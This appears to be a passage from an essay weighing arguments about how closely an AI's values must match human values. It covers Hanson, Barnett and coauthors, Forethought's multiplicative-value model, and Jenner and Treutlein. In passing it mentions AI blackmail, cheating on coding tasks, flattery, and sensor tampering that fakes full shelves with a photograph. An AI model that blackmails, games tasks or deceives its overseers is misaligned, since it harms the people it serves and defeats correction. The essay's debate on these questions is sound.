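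One commenter answered that although most ways of putting iron together don't make a good engine, not every change to an engine's design will ruin it. Random changes will, but changes by knowledgeable and well-intentioned engineers may not. In the same way, people who love fun can keep it in the world by deliberately making other people who love it. Another reader pointed out that hearts have evolved for 500 million years without an engineer, and most hearts today are much better than the first ones because animals with bad hearts died.

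Both analogies suggest that changes are safe as long as something keeps correcting the bad ones. Parents and neighbours correct bad changes in human values, and developers can correct them in an AI for as long as the system accepts correction. Hanson's doubt about early influence therefore matters more to the argument than his comparison of speeds.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to treat descendants differently in their supplement, though they don't address Hanson directly there. They write that people "invisibly share an enormous reef of values", which is why an innocent-sounding request to another person seldom goes badly wrong. Our descendants would presumably inherit many of those values, whereas an AI would have to learn them. How many they would inherit depends on how far the values come from genes rather than culture. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard culture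 as minor compared with DNA. If most shared values are cultural, our descendants are less likely to keep them than it seems, but an AI trained on human culture may also be closer to us than Yudkowsky and Soares allow in their book.

### Are training errors the size of human differences?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that AI's failures so far look human. Yudkowsky and Soares list behaviours they consider signs of alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and antisemitism. Barnett and his coauthors point out that people behave in all of these ways too. Since Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making humans more intelligent, they should presumably also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

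The essay also compares training with upbringing, as Grace does. Evolution can shape behaviour only through the genome, but both training and human learning directly adjust the network that produces behaviour. Someone raised in a culture where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. If training works similarly, its errors should be about as large as the differences between people.

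Barnett and his coauthors quote a warning from Yudkowsky and Soares against reading much into a model's friendly manner, because developers trained it to sound that way and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. They reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, yet suspecting a plot to poison everyone is implausible without specific evidence.

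The cookie comparison is less convincing than the point about human-like failures. We trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about what people are like, and whether AIs have similar motives is in dispute. But the same reasoning weakens the list of alien drives. If we discount a system's kindness as evidence of human motives because it was trained on human text, we should also discount its human-like blackmail as evidence of alien motives.

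A reader of the essay made a different objection, that AIs could be dangerous without being alien. Any one person who became superintelligent would pose a high risk of disaster, the reader argued, because that person would have preferences that others don't share. Barnett and his coauthors expect AIs to become powerful gradually, as enhanced humans would, which would let people find and correct problems along the way. Their reassurance therefore depends on the transition being slow as well as on AIs' values being close to ours.

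### When one flaw costs most of the value

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that the future could lose most of its value even if an AI's values fall within the range of ordinary human opinion and nobody dies. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives without war or environmental destruction. Yet this world might treat digital minds as property or have far fewer people than it should, and its inhabitants might not notice anything wrong.

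Moral theories that support the same policies today could also lead to very different futures. Whether wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied desires, or goods such as knowledge and friendship, it makes sense to give people money, education and healthcare. But a civilization that could design new minds would have to choose between the theories. Machines that felt nothing but bliss would be ideal if wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, but nearly worthless if it consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship.

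Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors. In their toy model, each of five independent factors is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average future is then worth 0.03, and one in a thousand is worth at least 0.48. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, only 7% of 0.48. Many small flaws can also cause a large loss. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* gives the example of ten factors at 0.9 each, whose product is only 0.35.

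This seems to conflict with the earlier result that slightly wrong weights on ten things that multiply together reduced the value of the outcome by only 2%. In that model each thing had an exponent of about a tenth, so a future that scored 0.9 on all ten was worth 0.9. The plain product raises that value to the tenth power, which gives about 0.35. Both formulas rank every future in the same order and differ only in how they rank gambles. With the plain product, a 36% chance of a perfect future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed future that scores 0.9 on everything. With the exponents, the chance would have to be above 90% for the gamble to be better.

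So the value lost to many small flaws depends partly on how much risk of extinction you would accept for a chance at the best feasible future. Forethought defines amounts of value by such gambles, and admits that its conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best feasible future, we should prefer a 50-50 gamble between that future and extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would refuse this gamble, and anyone who refuses it after careful thought has a reason to reject the plain product.

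*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures of negative value. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be negative, but a future full of suffering could be worse than an empty one. The model may therefore understate how much a single bad factor can lower the value of a future.

Forethought also doubts that modest resources would satisfy many plausible values. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal civilization that filled our galaxy would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. A ceiling on value would make a good future easier to reach, unless good and bad things have separate ceilings. On one natural version of that view, using one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things would lose at least half the achievable value. Values that subtract the bad from the good before applying a fairly low ceiling are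 easier to satisfy, though Forethought thinks they have other serious problems.

Grace uses a different standard, so none of this directly refutes her. Forethought compares a future with the best one people could achieve, while she compares an AI's future with the one you should otherwise expect, which would be shaped mostly by other people. On many moral views, the world people have made is already a catastrophe, for example because of more than 70 million abortions a year on a pro-life view, or millions of preventable deaths among children on a cosmopolitan one. An AI that did no worse could pass Grace's test and still lose most of the value the future could have had.

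### Differences of another kind

Jenner and Treutlein accept that people tolerate one another's values, but doubt that this shows how much error in an AI is tolerable. The differences between people seem to them like the uniformly small errors that the 2ε bound covers. They worry about training errors that are large but confined to a few situations, such as sensor tampering, which presumably everyone would object to if they knew about it.

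In the warehouse example, Ann and Ben might disagree about which goods to stock, but neither wants a photograph of full shelves in front of empty ones. Measuring their disagreement, however carefully, would give no information about how highly a trained system scores the photograph.

This is a strong objection to the calibration, although the claim that human differences are uniformly small is doubtful. If we rescale the scores in the utilitarian example so that each person's best option gets 1 and their worst gets 0, one person gives 1 and the other gives 0 to both the vast civilization and the end of all life. But this doesn't rescue Grace's argument. People can tolerate such differences partly because nobody has the power to act on them fully, so their tolerance is evidence about ordinary optimizers rather than the extraordinary ones she needs evidence about.

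Her comparison does count against the claim that every departure from one person's exact values is fatal, since the same claim would apply to the values of nearly everyone else. It could also support a more direct test than asking whether an AI's values are as close to yours as another person's are. People could look at the particular outcomes the AI would choose and ask whether they object to those more than they object to each other's choices. This test would rule out the photograph only if somebody had looked behind it.
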